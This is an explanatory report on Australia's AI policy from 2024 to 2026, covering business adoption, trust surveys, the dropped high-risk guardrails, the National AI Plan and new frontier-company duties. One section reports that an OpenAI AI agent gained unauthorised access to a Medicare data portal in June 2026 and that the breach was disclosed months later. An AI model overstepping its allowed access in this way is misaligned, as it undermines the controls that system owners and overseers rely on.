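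The best-known evidence on public trust is a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. According to the RBA's summary, Australians trust and use AI less than people in most other advanced economies, and they worry about cybersecurity and the loss of human contact. Most Australians in the survey also wanted AI to be regulated, which neither a business nor the Centre can do. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), on a study with Google, lists worries about personal data and a lack of training and skills as barriers. Voluntary guidance may help individual firms earn trust, but it is unlikely to be enough to make the public as a whole trust AI.

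The Melbourne and KPMG survey found that people tend to use AI more in countries where they trust it more, but they may come to trust AI by using it. Organisations in the Index with at least four years' experience of AI scored 54 for responsible practice, against 42 for the others. Fifth Quadrant takes this to mean that experience produces both maturity and trust. If so, adoption partly comes before responsible practice and trust, whereas the Centre's strategy puts them first.

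The Pulse doesn't settle the question, because the reasons owners give for avoiding AI don't necessarily show what would change their minds. Owners may also hesitate for reasons other than distrust. The Human Technology Institute and the economic research institute e61 argue that unclear rules have made firms and workers uncertain, and that more predictable regulation would help them invest.

There is more evidence that AI can make firms more productive, but much of it compares firms that already differed. According to Fifth Quadrant, leading organisations that follow AI standards report benefits such as greater efficiency at nearly three times the rate of the lowest group. Fifth Quadrant credits the standards, but the leading group includes a larger share of big enterprises, which have more money and staff to make AI work. Deloitte estimates that a business could raise its profitability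 by 45 per cent by moving from "basic" to "intermediate" use of AI, and by 111 per cent with the next step. Its modelling has a similar weakness if it relies on comparisons between firms. Much of the difference in gains as large as these probably comes from how well the more advanced firms are run.

The RBA notes that firms that are already more productive are more likely to adopt AI. In the Bureau of Statistics survey, 19 per cent of small businesses that were innovating in other ways used AI, almost five times the rate among those that weren't. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at the University of Cambridge, compared AI adoption in British firms with the quality of their management, and warned that a comparison at one point in time could not show whether AI had raised productivity.

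Adoption also has to go beyond occasional chatbot use. In NAB's research, only about one in five SMEs that used AI reported transformational improvements. Information Age quotes Treasury's advice that productivity gains require "changes to processes, business models, management practices and workforce skills". These changes take time and can be costly. The RBA cites early evidence that established manufacturers became less productive at first when they adopted AI, because they had to reorganise their work before they could benefit.

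## Binding rules and economic policy, 2024 to 2026

The Centre can only advise, so ministers decide whether businesses must follow any of its recommendations. In September 2024 the government proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI. It dropped the proposal in December 2025, and in November 2026 it announced different rules for the companies that build the most capable models. These rules do not apply to ordinary businesses that use AI.

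### How the 2024 proposal defined "high-risk"

The department's proposals paper would have brought AI under the mandatory guardrails in two ways. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, would have counted automatically, because their developers can't foresee everything people will do with them. Any other system would have counted if its intended or foreseeable use was risky enough. To judge that, an organisation would have considered possible harm to:

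- people's human rights
- their physical or mental health and safety
- their legal position, or something of similar importance to them, such as getting a home
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

The next step would have been to assess how severe and how widespread the harm could be. Software that decides who gets a mortgage would probably have met the test, unlike software that recommends songs.

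Principles like these can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, but they leave a firm with a borderline system unsure whether it is covered, even after paying for legal advice. A fixed list is clearer but goes out of date. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the Senate committee then studying AI adoption recommended principles along with a list of examples, and asked for the list to include large language models.

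The proposals paper also set out three ways to legislate. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law that set common definitions for those laws, or pass a single AI law for the whole economy. The Australian Government (2024) allowed four weeks for comments, until 4 October. In November the Senate committee recommended the single law. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, four months after abandoning the guardrails.

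### The Productivity Commission's advice

In an interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until regulators had checked existing laws for gaps. It reasoned that most harms from AI are familiar, such as discrimination or misleading conduct, and already illegal, so nobody could know whether the guardrails were necessary until the checks were complete. Where regulators found a gap, the Commission said, the government should first try to close it with a rule that applies whatever technology a firm uses, and should write AI-specific rules only if that failed.

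The Commission kept to this position in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, which calls AI-specific regulation a "last resort" and warns that poorly designed rules could stifle adoption. It thinks AI will probably raise multifactor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together) by more than 2.3 per cent over ten years, and labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent. It put the gain at A$116 billion.

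These figures are consistent under some common assumptions. Labour productivity rises by more than multifactor productivity because firms respond to better technology by investing more per worker. In a standard growth model, the rise in labour productivity equals the rise in multifactor productivity divided by labour's share of national income. With a share of about 54 per cent, 2.3 per cent ÷ 0.54 gives roughly 4.3 per cent. Australia produces about A$2.7 trillion a year, and 4.3 per cent of that is A$116 billion, so the figure appears to be the extra output in a single year once the gains have arrived. It also depends on people working as many hours as before, so workers displaced by AI would have to find other jobs.

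The Commission acknowledges "considerable uncertainty", and its estimate is modest compared with the A$170 billion to A$600 billion that Husic had used. Spread over ten years, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. That would still be welcome, because Australia's labour productivity grew by an average of only 1.1 per cent a year in the decade to 2020, the slowest rate in 60 years.

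But the A$116 billion is a forecast of what AI might add, and it doesn't measure how much of that gain the guardrails would have prevented. The guardrails would have left most low-risk uses alone, and if Husic was right that protection builds trust and trust leads to adoption, they might even have increased the gain. The Commission's stronger argument is that a government should know what its laws already cover before it adds to them. The drawback is that people harmed in the meantime must rely on whatever protection exists.

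### The National AI Plan and the Centre's part in it

Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic as industry minister, released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. It dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, which regulators would enforce in their own fields. It also provided A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute and gave the National AI Centre a larger role in coordinating support for businesses.

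The Australian AI Safety Institute is the government's source of technical expertise on AI risks. Ayres and Charlton announced it in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* in November 2025, during a National AI Week that the Centre hosted. They said it would test what new systems can do, share the results, advise where laws might need updating, and work with the Centre. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by six ministers including Rowland and Wells, reports that by July 2026 the institute had begun testing frontier systems and started research with CSIRO on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It had also finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of many AI agents acting together.

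The plan has three goals, and the Centre contributes to them unequally. "Capture the opportunity" is largely about investment, particularly in data centres, which house the computers that run AI. "Spread the benefits" covers most of the Centre's work, because the benefits can't reach small firms that don't use AI. The Centre's guidance belongs under "keep Australians safe", and it became more important to government policy after the government dropped the guardrails.

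Data centres and small businesses' adoption of AI both support economic growth, but neither guarantees the other. A data centre in Sydney can be used to train models for an American company, and a café in Ballarat can use a chatbot that runs in Oregon. Building a data centre adds to investment immediately, whereas productivity across the economy depends on thousands of firms changing how they work. The government gave the Centre the slower job of helping firms make those changes.

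### The case against the plan

Critics could cite the government's own finding on existing law. In January 2024 it found that the law probably did too little to prevent harm from AI before it happened, and it proposed the guardrails to fix that. Two years later it had withdrawn them, and the problem remained unresolved. The guardrails would have required testing before a program was used to screen job applicants. Without them, an applicant rejected by a biased program may have a claim under discrimination law, but she first has to suspect the program and then find evidence that only the employer or its supplier holds.

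Ayres and Charlton replied that Australia "already has strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and fair competition, and that the institute would help to find what was missing. This is a reasonable way to find gaps, but the institute can only advise that a law needs changing, and ministers and parliament have to act. In July 2026 ministers proposed further work on privacy, consumer law and automated decisions, in effect accepting that the critics were at least partly right.

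A second complaint was that the plan lacked measurable targets. Without a figure and a date, nobody can tell whether the government has spread the benefits of AI. For example, the government could have aimed to raise the share of small firms that test AI before using it on customers, and asked the Centre to report progress every year. Ayres said the government would refine the plan as the technology changed, but it could have set more targets and still revised them from time to time.

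The critics' third point was that most Australians want AI to be regulated. In 2025 the government answered that the institute would earn public confidence by working openly. However, people who want rules may not be satisfied with an organisation that tests AI but can't punish anyone. Majority support for regulation doesn't show which rules are worth having, and some survey respondents who favour it might object to the paperwork if they ran a business. By mid-2026 the government had changed its answer.

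### The July speech

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* quotes him as calling them "clear, consistent and mandatory". The Office of AI opened in his department the same day to put the standards into practice. SBS described the announcement as a shift from the previous light-touch approach.

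The most detailed rules were about electricity and water. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) says that large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their use when the grid needed it and use water as efficiently as possible. The government also promised that artists and journalists would keep control over whether AI companies train on their work. SBS reports that the standards would also cover education and training, workplace rights and productivity, but that there was pressure for more detail and firmer action on the risks of AI itself.

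The safety priorities followed a week later. The six ministers promised a digital duty of care, which would legally require technology companies to anticipate harm and design against it. They would consult on a second round of privacy reform and develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. They would also examine whether consumer law could deal with surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses customers' data to set the prices they pay, and with AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf. Several of these priorities were commitments to consult or examine, so they did not yet impose any requirements. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy but questioned how well the priorities fitted together.

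The government still pursued AI investment alongside safety. Computer Weekly reported that Albanese told investors clear rules and faster approvals would make Australia more attractive. Anthropic, a US developer of frontier models, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April and had reportedly warned that its investment depended on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. In August, Albanese told the Business Council of Australia that he wanted frontier AI and large training centres, provided that they kept their social licence, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026).

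### The Medicare portal and the six duties

In June 2026 an AI agent of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it in September, when OpenAI reported it. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the effect on systems was minor but called both the delay and the access "completely unacceptable", according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

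The incident exposed a gap that better guidance for small business could not have filled. The developer was responsible for containing the agent and knew about the breach before the government did. OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the inquiry called for independent experts inside the leading companies, and for security agencies to get early access to new models from companies that train in Australia.

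On 10 November Albanese announced six legal duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. The duties include:

- letting independent evaluators test their models
- keeping security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- publishing their safety and security frameworks, which explain how they manage risks
- notifying the government rapidly of incidents.

White also lists risk assessments as a requirement. The regulator would get technical advice from the AI Safety Institute and could impose significant penalties. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government had not specified these penalties.

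On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that two of these were to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review did not create a duty to report. A similar incident in December 2026 would still come before any of the new legislation.

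The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This is much narrower than the 2024 proposal. A recruitment agency that ranks applicants with a frontier model would be a customer of a regulated company and have no duties of its own under the scheme. It might benefit indirectly by learning more from independent tests about what it is buying. But an evaluator who checks whether a model can hack a government website won't discover that the agency has told the model to favour applicants from certain suburbs.

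Ministers now present binding safeguards as a source of trust. "Strong safeguards help build trust," the six ministers wrote in July, arguing that people and businesses would then adopt AI more confidently. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes a speech in which Albanese described the standards as a way of "building Australians' confidence and trust in AI". Husic had made nearly the same argument for the 2024 guardrails. In between, Ayres and Charlton credited an institute without enforcement powers with much the same effect. Ministers have claimed that trust leads to adoption under each policy, so the claim can't explain why the government preferred one policy to another.

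Still, aiming the duties at frontier companies makes some sense. A physiotherapy clinic can't reassure its patients about how OpenAI contains its agents, but a regulator might be able to. The government has offered no measurement of whether that would persuade more clinics to use AI.

### What the parliamentary committee recommended for small firms

Both houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the inquiry that had heard from OpenAI, on 20 August 2026. Baker McKenzie lists productivity, barriers to adoption, skills, copyright and national security among its subjects. The committee delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations.

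Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee found SMEs wanted to use AI more but lacked the capacity and money. In Recommendation 44, the committee asks the government to work with unions and industry so that AI makes organisations more productive, benefiting both the business and its workers, "especially for Small and Medium Enterprises". It also recommends programs and awareness campaigns to show businesses what they could gain. Much of this resembles what the Centre already does. But the committee's diagnosis differs from the distrust reported in the Centre's own survey, perhaps because that question was for firms with no plans to adopt AI, while the committee was concerned with firms that wanted to use it more.

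The committee also heard that staff often feel that management imposes AI on them, and it recommended consulting them earlier. This concerns trust within the firm, which an owner can influence.

Some in the technology industry thought the help for small firms should be more practical. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, Angad Soin of the accounting software company Xero proposed vouchers that would pay part of the cost of approved AI tools. Xero could gain from vouchers, but they would address the shortage of money more directly than another awareness campaign. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress objected that the SME recommendations were about productivity and neglected cybersecurity, even though attackers often reach large organisations through small suppliers. A campaign could make that problem worse if it persuades small suppliers to connect AI agents to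 their customers' systems without helping them secure those agents.

The committee supported the proposed regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also wanted more data centres, with some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The government has yet to turn any of the recommendations into law.

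### Which rules bind ordinary businesses

The rules on automated decisions that start on 10 December 2026 apply beyond AI companies and predate the change of policy in July. Parliament passed them in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. They cover federal agencies and businesses subject to the Privacy Act, mainly those with an annual turnover above A$3 million. The Privacy Act also covers some smaller businesses, including private health providers and firms that trade in personal information. It would therefore cover the physiotherapy clinic whatever its size, but might not cover a small letting agency.

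An organisation must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and what kinds of decisions these are. The rule also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to making such a decision, so a lender that scores applicants by computer would have to disclose this even if an employee makes the final decision. The rule applies whether or not the program uses AI. It probably wouldn't cover the clinic's note-drafting tool unless the tool also influenced decisions about treatment.

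These duties require disclosure, but they don't require a business to test its software, explain an individual decision or let a person review it, all of which the Centre recommends. Someone who never reads privacy policies may not learn that a business used software to help reject them.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for AI Adoption | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Voluntary |
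| Privacy rules on automated decisions | Federal agencies and businesses under the Privacy Act | Law; starts 10 December 2026 |
| Six safety and security duties | Frontier AI companies | Announced; legislation expected in early 2027 |
| Data-centre standards | Large data centres | Announced; legislation expected in early 2027 |
| Digital duty of care | Online services; ministers also intend it for AI companies | Senate committee reported on a bill in November 2026 |

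The last of these could matter to a business that runs an online service. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers risk assessments, protections for children and complaints procedures. A shop that uses AI to plan its stock has little to do with these subjects. The six duties and the data-centre standards do not apply to it either, nor do the new privacy rules unless it uses computers to make significant decisions about people.
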